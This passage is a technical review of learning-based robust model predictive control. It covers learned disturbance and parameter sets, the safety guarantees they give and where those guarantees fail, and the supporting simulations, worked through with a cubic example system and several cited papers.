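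These sets shrink as data accumulate, unlike a fixed hull of residuals. But planning with them is harder, because future residuals depend on future states, which depend on earlier residuals. Bujarbaruah and colleagues work forwards along the plan. For each step, they enclose the possible states, then the possible residuals at those states, and then the states that could follow. They simplify the enclosures to ellipsoids and polytopes, so a new set can extend beyond the old one even though the exact set has shrunk. To preserve recursive feasibility, they require the plan to handle only residuals that lie in both the new set and the old one.

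With few data, the uncertainty over the whole operating region may be so large that no terminal set exists. The algorithm then applies exploratory actions until one exists. The safety proof covers only the control phase that follows, so the engineer needs another way to keep the system safe during exploration. The method also assumes that the controller computes every residual exactly and that L is known for the whole region.

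Random disturbances complicate this approach, since two residuals at the same state can differ. One option is to estimate the disturbance separately, as *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) does with transitions that start near zero and have no control input. The next state is then almost entirely disturbance. In the cubic example, a transition that starts within 0.01 of zero estimates d to within about 0.009. The controller can then use one bound for the disturbance and another for the model error. This works only if the disturbance near zero is representative of the disturbance elsewhere, which would not be true of a valve that shakes more at high pressure.

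A controller can also track the model error as it runs, which requires less prior knowledge but a stronger assumption about the near future. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) describes a controller that bases its error bound on a smoothed average of the size of recent residuals, computed from noisy measurements. The analysis assumes that the model error does not increase within the planning window. Moving from s = 0.5 to s = 0.9375 breaks this assumption, because the error grows more than sixfold in a single step. The assumption is more plausible for a slow change, such as wear, than for a move into a new region.

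### Giving the model more terms

An engineer can try to include the omitted term instead of bounding it. If the model has the form θ₁s + θ₂s³ + a, the true system corresponds to θ₁ = 0.9 and θ₂ = 0.1. The residual is then just d, which has the same distribution everywhere, so data from |s| ≤ 0.5 can support a conclusion about s = 1.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning*, write the state-dependent part of the system as a matrix of unknown coefficients times a list of known functions (basis functions). This makes the model linear in its unknown coefficients, though it is nonlinear in the state. They use the data and an assumed bound on the disturbance to find a set of possible values for the coefficients, and the controller protects against every model in that set.

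The true nonlinearity must be a combination of the chosen functions. Wei and colleagues consider this reasonable for many mechanical and electrical systems, where the form of the equations is known from physics and only the coefficients are unknown. They also assume a quadratic inequality that bounds the nonlinear functions in terms of the state. The term s³ satisfies such a bound for |s| ≤ 1, where |s³| ≤ |s|, but no bound of this simple form holds for all s.

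A wrong choice of functions can be hard to detect. For example, 0.1s³ and 0.4s⁵ never differ by more than about 0.0023 when |s| ≤ 0.5, which is small compared with disturbances of up to 0.05. They differ by 0.3 at the limit, s = 1, so a cubic model fitted near zero could match the data well and still be badly wrong there. Even with the right functions, extrapolation magnifies small errors in the coefficients. An error in θ₂ has eight times as much effect at s = 1 as at s = 0.5, so the controller must account for the whole range of coefficients consistent with the data.

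Another way to relax the fixed linear model is to let A and B vary with a measured quantity, called the scheduling signal. Wang and Angeli (2026), in *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control*, design a tube controller for systems where this dependence is affine. They build the predictions and tubes from noisy trajectories without first identifying a model, and the online problem remains a quadratic program, for which fast solvers exist.

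Wang and Angeli's guarantee requires a known bound on the measurement noise and advance knowledge of the scheduling signal over the planning horizon. These conditions can suit a machine that follows a known speed schedule, but they fit the cubic system less well. If 0.9s + 0.1s³ is written as (0.9 + 0.1p)s with p = s², the future values of p depend on the plan and the disturbances, so the controller cannot know them in advance. Wang and Angeli leave errors in the predicted signal to future work. They also require the recorded trajectories to cover the continuations that the controller may need, which depends on the choice of experiments.

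Zanon and Gros suggest a more modest change, in which the controller would keep one fixed linear model for safety and use other models, possibly nonlinear, to predict the cost. Learning could then improve the controller's economic decisions without requiring all the residuals to be recomputed. W would be no more reliable, because it would still come from the linear model and the states visited so far.

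### Learning which controller settings are safe

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Given observed values of a function, it predicts the value at any other point, with a standard deviation that usually grows with distance from the data. An engineer can use one to model the residual as a function of state and action. Bujarbaruah, Nair and Borrelli object that the resulting bounds are only probabilistic and so cannot guarantee that a controller will always respect its constraints. The probabilities also depend on the assumed distribution over functions, which determines how smoothly the predictions continue beyond the data.

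In *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri use Gaussian processes differently. They do not model residuals at all. After each run of a task, they record the controller's parameters and the largest constraint violation, which is negative if the system stayed within its limits. A Gaussian process for each constraint then predicts this value for parameters that the controller has not tried. Reinforcement learning may choose new parameters only if

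μ + Φ⁻¹(β)σ ≤ 0,

where μ is the predicted value, σ is its standard deviation, β is the required probability of safety and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. For β = 0.95, this number is about 1.64. A prediction of −0.10 passes the test if σ is 0.05 but fails if σ is 0.07.

This approach deals with the feedback loop directly because it relates each policy to its own outcome. In the cubic example, the parameter could be the target r, and one run at r = 0.9375 would show that the setting is unsafe. The prediction model can be nonlinear and can change during learning. But the controller may have to violate a limit to find where the unsafe settings begin, which is acceptable in a simulator or a plant that tolerates violations, but not in many other systems.

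Airaldi and co-authors assume that the parameters alone determine whether a run is safe, so they consider a repeated task with the same start and end conditions. A drone that learned to cross a room safely from one corner would have no evidence that it could cross safely from another. They also assume that the unknown function follows the chosen Gaussian process and that the observation noise is independent and normally distributed.

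Early in learning, there may be no parameters that pass the test. The algorithm then lowers β repeatedly until some pass. If β starts at 0.95 and shrinks by 10% each time, it drops below 0.5 after seven reductions. Φ⁻¹(β) is then negative, so the test can accept parameters whose predicted outcome is a violation. The authors acknowledge that this trades safety for feasibility and suggest keeping a known safe setting as a backup, which seems essential for a safety-critical plant.

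### Weighting data by distance

Conformal prediction needs no prior over functions, but its standard form requires exchangeable data. *When Environments Shift* handles a change of distribution by enlarging the conformal bound according to an assumed limit on the size of the change. That limit has to be large in the cubic example, because the residual ranges at s = 0.5 and s = 0.9375 overlap by only about 30%. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event, is therefore 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

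Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, instead give more weight to data near the planned state and action. Their model is a neural network, and a second network estimates the shape of its error as an ellipsoid. They set the ellipsoid's size at each planned point by giving each calibration error a weight of ρ^D, where D is the distance from the planned point to the point where the error was measured and ρ is between 0 and 1. They treat the unknown error at the planned point as infinite and give it a weight of 1. The size is then a high weighted quantile of all these errors.

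Far from the data, the infinite value carries a larger share of the total weight. If its share exceeds the allowed risk α, the ellipsoid becomes infinitely large and no robust plan is possible. In their tests, Srinivasan and colleagues set α to 0.1/15, or 0.67%, for each step of a 15-step plan. Suppose ρ = 0.01 and all calibration points are at a distance of 0.5, so each has a weight of 0.1. With 1,000 points, the infinite value's share is 1/101, or 0.99%, so the bound is infinite. Increasing the number of points to 2,000 lowers the share to 1/201, or 0.50%, which makes the bound finite.

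A finite bound can still be wrong, and more data from one state can make the controller less conservative at another without making the bound there more accurate. If those 2,000 points come from s = 0.5 in the cubic example, the method gives a bound of about 0.062 at s = 1, but 88% of the residuals there exceed it. The second network cannot correct the bound, because in one dimension its estimate cancels out of the calculation.

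The theorem remains true because it subtracts a coverage gap from the guaranteed probability. To bound the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues assume a Lipschitz-like condition on the error distribution: the total variation distance between the distributions at two points is at most ε times the distance between the points. Near s = 1 in the cubic example, ε must be at least 3, because the model error changes by 0.3 per unit of state and the disturbance has a total width of only 0.1. The gap can then be as large as 6D, where D is the distance between the data and the planned state. Keeping the gap below five percentage points requires data within about 0.008 of the planned state, and at a distance of 0.5 the theorem guarantees nothing.

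The drift assumption is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a plant without random disturbances, so the model error at a given state and action is a single number. Read literally, their assumption then compares distributions that are each concentrated on one value, and the total variation distance between them is 1 if the values differ even slightly. Random disturbances, such as d in the cubic example, spread out the errors and make the assumption more plausible.

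The method is therefore best suited to short excursions from the data. The planner can penalize distance from the calibration points, and the controller adds new errors to the calibration set as it moves, which reduces the gap around the states it visits. But the new data are correlated over time, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate the independence their analysis assumes. They also subtract a term for the width of the tube, since the true state may differ from the planned one.

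Replanning weakens the guarantee further, as it does for Calafiore's tube. Each new plan adds at least 0.67 percentage points to the bound on the total risk, so the bound reaches 100% after 150 plans even if the coverage gap is zero.

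## How the set changes as data accumulate

As data accumulate, a disturbance set fitted to residuals grows, while a parameter set shrinks. Growth is harder for a running controller to handle. A plan that is safe for every model in a parameter set stays safe when the set shrinks. But a larger disturbance set tightens the limits, so a plan that met them before may no longer do so.

### Enlarging the set after a coverage failure

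When a new residual w falls outside W, Zanon and Gros move out every facet that it has crossed:

mᵢ ← max(mᵢ, Mᵢw).

Suppose W is the square that allows errors of up to 0.05 in each coordinate. If the next residual is (0.06, −0.01), the right-hand facet moves out to 0.06 and the other three stay where they are.

Gao and colleagues instead solve a linear program at every step. It minimizes the same proxy for volume as their first program, but with only two conditions on the data. The new set must contain the latest residual, and no facet may lie inside its old position:

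θₖ₋₁ + Vyₖ₋₁ ≤ θₖ + Vyₖ.

The old set represents all the earlier residuals, so the computer can delete them and the program stays the same size. But any surplus area the program includes stays in every later set. The simpler rule of Zanon and Gros adds no such surplus because it moves each facet only as far as the new residual requires.

Nesting the sets also means that if the first learned set misses a new disturbance with probability at most ε, so does every later one, although the proven ε doesn't improve with more data. Nesting saves computation too. To enforce the limits over an infinite future, Gao and colleagues check a finite number of steps, chosen so that all later checks are unnecessary. A larger disturbance set admits fewer plans, so those later checks remain unnecessary as the set grows, and the number of steps has to be calculated only once.

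Their disturbance set shrinks once, before the controller starts, when the first program replaces the conservative prior set W₀ with a smaller set around the initial data. After that it can only grow, and never beyond W₀. They design the shape of the tube for W₀, so it is wide enough for every set learned later. The smaller initial set gives the controller more room, but it only probably contains the next disturbance, whereas W₀ is assumed to contain every disturbance.

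### How often the set grows

Suppose that the residuals are independent draws from one distribution, the F facet directions are fixed, and each facet lies at the largest value observed so far. By the ranking argument, the kth residual moves a given facet with a probability of at most 1/k. The expected number of facet moves between n₁ and n₂ residuals is therefore at most

F(1/(n₁ + 1) + … + 1/n₂) ≤ F ln(n₂/n₁).

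Four facets together move about 18 times between 100 and 10,000 residuals, and another 18 times between 10,000 and a million. At ten steps a second, the first 18 moves take 17 minutes and the next 18 take more than a day. There may be fewer coverage failures than moves, because a residual near a corner can move two facets at once.

Enlargements become rare, but they never stop if the distribution is continuous. In that case, the probability that a given facet does not move while the data record doubles in length is exactly one half, regardless of when it last moved. After a year of data, the facet therefore has an even chance of moving within the next year, even if there has been no recent enlargement.

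The bound on the number of moves does not limit their size. If the disturbance is uniform on an interval, the moves shrink as the facet approaches the endpoint. If the probability of exceeding x falls off as 1/x, each new maximum has a one-half probability of being at least twice the old one. The number of moves is the same in both cases, but in the second, W soon becomes too large for any plan to be feasible.

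When reinforcement learning also changes the facet directions, the formula no longer applies, but coverage failures can't happen more often than the residual hull gains a new vertex. By Efron's identity, residual k is a new vertex with probability E[Vₖ]/k. If the hull had 28 vertices on average, as in the two-state test, about 28 ln 10 = 64 new residuals would become vertices between 1,000 and 10,000 residuals. The facets of a box with fixed directions would move about nine times over the same period.

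Zanon and Gros suggest capping the number of stored vertices, which makes the set somewhat more conservative. In the plane, for example, one can often remove an edge of the hull by extending its two neighbours until they meet. The new set has one fewer vertex and still contains all the data, but it also contains a small triangle where no residual has occurred.

All these counts assume that the distribution stays the same. When a controller moves into states where its model is worse, as in the cubic example, coverage failures can come one after another.

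### Keeping the controller running

Suppose the earlier scalar system, s₊ = s + a + w, has an upper limit of 1 on the state, a W that allows errors of up to 0.1, and an actuator that can apply at most 0.2 in either direction. The controller plans for a next state of 0.9, but the residual is 0.18, so the state becomes 1.08. The enlargement rule then moves the upper side of W to 0.18, so the next prediction must be at most 0.82, but the actuator can only bring it down to 0.88. The planning problem therefore has no solution, and a controller that requires one has no action to apply.

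Zanon and Gros avoid this by softening the constraints. At each step of the plan, the predicted state may exceed its tightened limits by a slack σₖ ≥ 0, which adds ρσₖ to the cost. In the example, the controller uses a slack of 0.06 at the next step and applies the full −0.2. Limits on the actions stay hard because an actuator can't exceed its range.

The penalty is proportional to the slack so that the softened problem can have the same solution as the original whenever the original has one. This holds if ρ is larger than the most the controller could reduce its objective by loosening a limit by one unit, because the penalty for a violation then outweighs the gain. A quadratic penalty would be almost zero for a very small violation, so the controller would usually accept one. The slack also ensures that the solution satisfies a regularity condition on its active constraints, which Zanon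 and Gros need to calculate the derivatives for learning.

Softening guarantees that the controller has an action to apply, but it doesn't restore safety. With a prediction of 0.88 and a residual of 0.18, the next state would be 1.06. Zanon and Gros acknowledge that safety may be lost whenever a residual falls outside the hull, but say that the controller typically recovers it quickly because W adapts at once. Recovery is probably quick in this example. If the next residual is zero, the state falls to 0.88, and an action of −0.06 then brings the next prediction within its limit. In the cubic example, however, the state violated its limit three times in a row while W was adapting.

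Sometimes the guarantee is lost permanently. If the actuator could apply only 0.15, repeated disturbances of 0.18 would raise the state by at least 0.03 per step, whatever the controller did. No terminal set exists for such a W, so no plan is robustly feasible from any state. The plant might still run for years without trouble, because such large disturbances may never occur in a row. But a robust guarantee must cover that sequence, so the engineer needs either a stronger actuator or a reason to rule the sequence out.

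A positive slack is a useful sign that the current plan no longer has its guarantee, but it doesn't warn of a residual that W does not yet include.

### Accepting an update from reinforcement learning

After a coverage failure, the controller must enlarge W to include the observed residual that fell outside it. The controller can postpone or reject an update from reinforcement learning, which may reshape W or change the feedback gain K to lower the cost.

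Zanon and Gros list three ways to keep the planning problem feasible through such updates: make the update only when the new problem has a solution, shorten the update until it does, or include feasibility as a constraint when computing the update. They had no feasibility problems in their simulations and left a closer study for later. Gros and Zanon (2020) then analysed all three methods in *Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees*.

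They prove in their first theorem that a sequence of safe controllers remains safe if each new one takes over only in a state where its own planning problem has a solution. The computer solves the old and new problems side by side and applies the old controller's action until it finds a solution to the new problem. This rule could block learning indefinitely, because the system may never reach such a state.

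Their example is the unstable system s₊ = 1.1s + 0.1a + w, where w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The state must not exceed 0.1, and the action must not exceed 10 − 0.5K, where K is the gain. Learning would raise K from 2 to 11, which lowers the largest action from 9 to 4.5. Without control, a negative state moves 10% further from zero at every step, so the new controller is too weak to bring the system back from far below zero.

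According to Gros and Zanon, the old controller can recover from states between −8.9 and 0.1, and the new one from states between −4.4 and 0.1. These intervals look slightly too wide. If the disturbance is −0.1 at every step, an action of 9 stops the state from falling further only if the state is at least −8, and an action of 4.5 only if it is at least −3.5. Either way, their system cannot switch to the new controller immediately, because it starts at −8.

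The second method, backtracking, shrinks the proposed update after a chosen number of failed attempts, by 10% each time in the example. As the update gets smaller, the regions in which the two controllers are feasible become almost identical, and the update stays blocked only if the state remains in the narrow strip between them forever. If the probability density of the next state never exceeds φ, the probability that the next state lands in the strip is at most φ times the strip's volume. For a disturbance distributed uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the density is 5, so the probability of landing in a strip 0.01 wide is at most 5%. The argument requires some randomness in every component of the state.

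The third method computes an update that is feasible by construction. The new controller must have a plan from every state that, according to the new W, could follow the current action. The controller can then update at every step. In the example, this was slower than backtracking because each early update reduced the largest action while the system still needed it to return to its operating range.

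These results depend on a probability σ that plays much the same role as η in the earlier paper and has the same weaknesses. Gros and Zanon give no general way to calculate σ, and it may no longer apply after an update moves a facet inwards.

The theory does not help with compulsory enlargements either. They follow an event that the safety proof assumes will not happen, and the controller can't wait for a convenient state before making them.

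Safe updates could still keep disturbing the system, so Gros and Zanon analyse stability separately. Between updates, each controller's optimal planned cost V(s) falls until the state reaches a region around its target. An update can raise V, but it should also bring the parameters θ closer to their final values θ*. Gros and Zanon therefore add the two together:

V(s) + ζ‖θ − θ*‖.

Suppose each update leaves the distance to θ* at no more than r times its previous value, with r below 1, and V changes by at most α per unit of parameter change. Then the sum falls at every update outside the target region if ζ ≥ α(1 + r)/(1 − r). For r = 0.9, this condition is ζ ≥ 19α.

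Learning from noisy data rarely makes such steady progress, and Gros and Zanon accept that this assumption holds only asymptotically. Without it, they prove the weaker result that the updates cause a bounded disturbance, which disappears once the parameters stop changing.

### Changing the nominal model

An update that changes A or B also changes the residuals. If the new model is Ã, B̃, b̃, each residual changes by

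(A − Ã)s + (B − B̃)a + b − b̃.

Changing b alone shifts every residual by the same amount, so shifting the stored vertices by that amount is enough. Changing A or B moves each residual by an amount that depends on its state and action, so Zanon and Gros have to recompute the residuals from all the recorded transitions.

The three transitions used earlier to compare the two kinds of set show why the old vertices aren't enough:

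| Transition (s → s₊) | Residual when θ = 0.8 | Residual when θ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 → 1.64 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| −1 → −0.88 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

With θ = 0.8, the second residual lies inside the hull, so the computer would delete it. With θ = 0.85, the second residual is the most extreme of the three. If the computer had kept only the first and third transitions, it would get a hull from −0.03 to 0 and miss half of the true range.

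Some transitions can still be deleted. Under every affine model, the residual is an affine function of the whole transition (s, a, s₊), so if a transition is a weighted average of others, its residual is the same weighted average of theirs. The computer therefore needs to keep only the transitions at the vertices of the convex hull of all transitions. For the evaporator, this hull has six dimensions instead of two, which usually makes a much larger share of the points vertices.

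If the model can change only slightly, the computer can delete more transitions. Suppose that θ will never move by more than 0.05 from its current value and that |s| is at most 2. Then no residual can move by more than 0.1, so any residual more than 0.2 inside the hull will stay inside it. The computer needs to keep only the transitions whose residuals are within 0.2 of the edge. Even after several updates, the 0.05 limit applies to the distance between θ and its value when the computer deleted the data.

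### How fast a parameter set shrinks

Li and colleagues stack the state and action into one vector z and the matrices A and B into one matrix θ. After T transitions, their parameter set is the intersection

Θ_T = {θ : xₜ₊₁ − θzₜ ∈ W for every t from 0 to T − 1},

where x is the state and W is the assumed disturbance set.

Consider the system x₊ = θx + w, and suppose that an experiment starts twice from x = 1 and leads to next states of 1.5 and −0.5. The result depends heavily on the assumed bound on |w|:

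| Assumed bound | θ allowed by 1.5 | θ allowed by −0.5 | Parameter set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 to 2.7 | −1.7 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | the single value 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 to 2.4 | −1.4 to 0.4 | empty |

If the true bound is 1, these two transitions determine θ exactly, because the disturbances were +1 and −1, the largest possible in each direction. In set membership, extreme disturbances narrow the set the most, whereas least squares averages them out.

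If every transition starts from x = 1 and w is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the expected width of the parameter set after T transitions is 4/(T + 1). A 95% least-squares confidence interval has a width of about 2.26/√T, so it shrinks more slowly as T grows.

| Transitions | Expected width of the parameter set | Width of the 95% least-squares interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
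| 100 | 0.040 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.023 |

The parameter set is also certain to contain θ if the bound is right, while the least-squares interval misses θ in about one dataset in twenty.

Li and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for linear control systems with several states and actions. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the diameter of the parameter set is at most of order

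n_x^1.5 (n_x + n_u)²/T,

where n_x and n_u are the numbers of state and action components. The error bound for least squares is of order √(n_x + n_u)/√T, so it depends less on the dimension but falls more slowly with T. In their simulations, the diameter of the parameter set grew much less with the dimension than the formula suggests, and they suspect that the steep dependence comes from the proof.

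The result needs three main assumptions. First, the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution with zero mean, inside a known box with the same bound for every component. Second, the bound is tight, meaning that for any ε > 0, every component of the disturbance has a positive probability of coming within ε of each limit. For the 1/T rate, this probability must be at least proportional to ε. Third, states and actions stay bounded and vary in every direction. Random noise added to the actions can provide this variation, but a robust controller must then treat the noise as part of the disturbance.

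The proof divides the record into blocks whose length grows only logarithmically with T. In each block, the data very likely vary enough that a given wrong model makes a noticeable prediction error at some step. If the disturbance at that step is close enough to the relevant limit, the model is ruled out. For a model that is wrong by δ, the probability of this is roughly proportional to δ, so the model is unlikely to remain in the set after all the blocks once δ is much larger than 1/T.

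The parameter set contains the true θ as long as every disturbance lies in W, but it may stop shrinking if the assumptions about randomness and variation do not hold. A loose disturbance bound also keeps the set from shrinking to a single point. In the example, if the assumed bound is 1.2 and the true bound is 1, the width cannot fall below 0.4, however many transitions start from x = 1.

### Learning the bound on the disturbance

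An engineer who doesn't know the bound could look for the smallest one that some model can satisfy:

w̄ = the minimum over θ of the largest |xₜ₊₁ − θzₜ| in the record.

This estimate can never exceed the true bound, because the true θ fits the data with errors no larger than that bound. With finite data the estimate is usually lower, because the largest disturbances may not have occurred yet and the minimization chooses θ to make the errors on the observed data as small as possible.

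Suppose that the true θ is 0.5, the true bound is 1, and the next states from x = 1 are 1.4 and −0.3, so the disturbances are 0.9 and −0.8. The minimization chooses θ = 0.55, which makes both errors 0.85 in size. If the engineer then uses 0.85 as the bound, the parameter set contains only 0.55. This suggests that θ is known exactly, even though the set excludes the true value.

Li and colleagues correct the estimate w̄ by adding a margin δ_T, which gives the upper confidence bound w̄ + δ_T. In the example, a margin of 0.2 raises the bound to 1.05, and the parameter set becomes 0.35 to 0.75, which contains 0.5. As data accumulate, w̄ rises towards the true bound and δ_T falls towards zero. With a suitable margin, the parameter set contains the true θ with high probability and still shrinks at a rate of about 1/T, though the bound on its diameter is larger by a factor of √n_x.

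The correction makes it unnecessary to know the bound, but the formula for δ_T includes the probability that a disturbance comes close to its limit and constants describing how much the states and actions vary. An engineer who overestimates this probability will choose too small a margin. The wide density in the earlier four-sample example rarely produces disturbances near its limits, so it would require a much larger margin than uniform noise.

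Computation also becomes harder, because every transition adds to the number of constraints on θ. Faster approximations exist, but their convergence rates are unknown, as Li and colleagues note.

### Other disturbance sets and nonlinear systems

Requiring one bound for all components is restrictive. If one component of the disturbance reaches ±1 and another only ±0.1, a bound of 1 for both is very loose for the second. At x = 1, the range for the second component's parameters could never become narrower than 1.8.

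*Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the result to any bounded convex disturbance set W with a nonempty interior. The analysis uses the probability that the disturbance falls in a thin slice of W next to a supporting hyperplane. For a polytope with uniform or truncated normal noise, this probability is proportional to the slice's thickness, so the diameter again falls at a rate of about 1/T.

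For a ball, a slice of thickness ε at the edge has a volume of order ε^((n+1)/2) in n dimensions, so disturbances fall there less often. The proven rate is T^(−2/(n+1)), which is T^(−2/3) in the plane, no better than least squares in three dimensions, and worse in higher ones. This rate may be pessimistic, since simulations with a Boeing 747 model show little difference between the shapes.

The parameter set can also converge when W is a polytope drawn around a rounder support, provided every facet touches the support. The four-sided sets of Zanon and Gros can therefore include corners where no disturbance ever falls, but a facet that does not touch the support leaves a permanent gap.

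Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) extend the 1/T rate to nonlinear systems in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*. The system must be a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients, and each function must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials qualify, so the model θ₁s + θ₂s³ + a from the cubic example does too. The result also requires a stable system, a tight bound, and random disturbances and inputs that take more than a few distinct values.

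The restriction to real-analytic functions is important because such a function cannot be zero over a whole region unless it is zero everywhere. Musavi and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with the system

x₊ = αf(x − 4) + βu + w,

where α and β are unknown, u is the input, f(x) is e^(−1/x²) for positive x, and f(x) is zero for all other x. The true values of α and β are both 1, u varies between −2 and 2, and w between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, the state never exceeds 3, so the term αf(x − 4) is always zero. The parameter set shrinks around β but learns nothing about α, even though f is infinitely differentiable.

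A disturbance set would not show this uncertainty. If the nominal model were u, the residuals would fill the interval from −1 to 1, and W would appear complete. The parameter set, however, still contains every value of α it started with, so a robust controller that uses it would act cautiously above 4. This works only because the engineer included f in the model.

### Forgetting old data

The discussion so far assumes that the system and the distribution of the disturbances stay the same over time. If either changes, the engineer may want to discard old data, and the risks differ for the two kinds of set.

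If the nominal model is fixed and all residuals are kept, a single storm or faulty sensor reading widens the disturbance set W permanently, which can make the controller too cautious. Keeping only the most recent residuals avoids this, but it also discards rare disturbances that could return. With four facets and a window of the last 1,000 residuals, the expected number of outward facet moves is 4/1,001 per step for a continuous distribution, and this rate does not fall as data accumulate. Over the next 999,000 steps, that is about 4,000 moves, compared with about 28 if all residuals are kept.

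For a parameter set, keeping old data can be unsafe. Suppose the transitions from x = 1 have narrowed θ to between 0.48 and 0.52, and wear then changes the true value to 0.8, which the old data exclude. The set becomes empty only when a disturbance above 0.72 occurs, which takes about seven steps on average if w is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Until then, every model the controller guards against is wrong. Discarding the old transitions would make the set larger, which would reduce performance but not safety.

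If the engineer knows how fast θ can change, the controller can loosen old constraints gradually instead of deleting them. If θ changes by at most 0.001 per step, the controller loosens a constraint from 100 steps ago by 0.1. The parameter set then no longer shrinks to a point. In this example, its average width levels off at about 0.11, because new transitions narrow the set only as fast as the old constraints loosen.

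## What simulations and hardware tests have shown

The measured failure rate of a learned set in operation depends on what the experimenters count. Some count coverage failures, and others count violations of the limits. Others report whether the planner always found a solution, or only the size of the set and the controller's operating cost. These measures can lead to different conclusions. For example, a plant that stays far from its limits can have many coverage failures and no violations.

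The number of runs matters too. If a controller fails in a fraction p of independent runs, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs still leave plausible:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

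### How W changed during learning

In the two-state test of Zanon and Gros, the target position is always exactly on a limit. It is −1 for the first 25 steps, 1 until step 120, and −1 again until the test ends at step 200. The controller cannot safely hold such a target, so it stops short by roughly the amount of the tightening. Reducing the tightening therefore lowers the cost.

The initial W was fairly conservative. During the first 25 steps, learning shrank W and fitted it most closely to the bottom-left corner of the octagon, which reduced the tightening and enlarged the terminal set. When the target moved to 1, W did not change at first, because M and m affect the predicted cost only when a tightened limit restricts the plan. The upper position limit did not do so until step 34. From then on, learning fitted W more closely to the top-right part of the octagon. The long-run tightening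 of that limit fell by about 0.019, or 1% of the permitted range, so the controller could hold the position that much closer to its target.

This is good evidence that the method reshapes W for the current task. It is weaker evidence of how much the reshaping improves performance, because Zanon and Gros give no cost for a controller with a fixed W. In a further run where learning also adjusted the feedback gain K, the tightening shrank, the terminal set grew and performance improved, but again the paper gives no numbers.

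Zanon and Gros also do not report how many residuals fell outside W or whether the state ever crossed a limit. They say that they had no feasibility problems, but softened constraints would prevent those anyway. The number of residuals outside W would have been informative because the record was so short. If the 200 residuals from the run were the only data, 28 of them, or 14%, were vertices of the hull, and 14% is also a rough estimate of how often the hull would miss the next residual. W must have missed less often because it was larger than the hull, but the published results do not show how much less.

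The evaporator test is longer, and it is harder because the nominal model is only a linearization. The feed concentration varied uniformly within 10% of its mean, and the feed flow within 5%. The feed temperature varied by up to 4 degrees in either direction, and the cooling water temperature by up to 5. Over 10,000 steps, learning adjusted W, the gain K and several terms of the controller's cost function. The terminal set was initially centred on a concentration of 29, well above the cheapest operating point, which is at the limit of 25.

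W grew during this test, mainly towards the top left, where it had fitted the uncertainty poorly. This growth and the change in K let the terminal set move closer to the lowest-cost operating point. The result is consistent with the argument that the smallest set need not be the best one for control, but it does not prove it. W, K and the cost function all changed together, and Zanon and Gros do not separate their effects or say how much the operating cost fell.

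The parameters stopped changing towards the end, which Zanon and Gros take as a sign that learning had converged. Convergence is weak evidence of coverage, because new extremes become rare in any long record, and the facets of W would also stop moving if the plant stayed in a small region where the linear model was accurate. A count of coverage failures over the last 5,000 steps would have been more useful. If there had been none and the steps were roughly independent, the failure rate per step would have been below about 0.06% with 95% confidence, at least for the states the plant was visiting. Zanon and Gros also warn that a linear controller may become unsafe on a strongly nonlinear plant.

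### Counting coverage failures

Bujarbaruah and colleagues counted coverage failures. Their simulated system has two states and is unstable, so without control a deviation grows by at least 20% per step. The controller steers the system from (0, 0) towards (27, 27) while keeping both states between −30 and 30. Each component of the disturbance lies between −3 and 3. The task lasts 20 steps, and the controller repeats it 30 times, updating its disturbance set after each repetition. They simulated this sequence 100 times with uniform disturbances and 100 times with disturbances from a normal distribution cut off at three standard deviations.

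One study compared its confidence supports, which enlarge the observed range to allow for unseen disturbances, with the plain hull of the data. The parameter α is the permitted probability of failing to cover the whole support.

| Disturbance | α | Coverage failures compared with the hull | Highest extra cost up to the fifth repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05 | 94% fewer on average | 13% |
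| Uniform | 0.70 | 61% fewer on average | 0.3% |
| Truncated normal | 0.05 | At least 99% fewer up to the third repetition, none afterwards | 10% |
| Truncated normal | 0.70 | At least 96% fewer up to the third repetition, none afterwards | 4% |

The extra cost is measured against a controller that knows the true support, so it is not the difference in cost between using the confidence support and using the hull. In this example, caution raises the cost mainly at the start, when there are few data. After five repetitions, the average cost was within 0.5% of the ideal for uniform disturbances and within 3% for truncated normal ones.

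The observed failure rates were also at least 60% to 80% below the chosen α. For uniform disturbances, a short calculation explains why. The box fails to contain the support with probability at most α, but even then it usually misses only a thin strip at the edge. Averaging over all possible datasets of n residuals, the probability that the next residual falls outside the box is at most

α/(n + 1).

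With α = 0.05 and 20 residuals from the first repetition, the box misses the next residual 0.24% of the time. By Efron's identity, the convex hull of the same 20 residuals misses it about 37% of the time. After 29 full repetitions, the miss rates are below 0.01% for the box and about 3% for the hull.

A hundred simulated sequences are too few to measure such small rates. If the box misses 0.24% of the time, a sample of 100 will contain no misses about four times out of five. The zeros in the table are compatible with rates of up to 3%. The calculation also implies reductions of more than 99% for α = 0.05 and more than 90% for α = 0.70, which are larger than the reported averages. Sampling noise may explain some of the difference. Another possible cause is that the algorithm ends a repetition as soon as the state violates a limit, which leaves fewer residuals to learn from.

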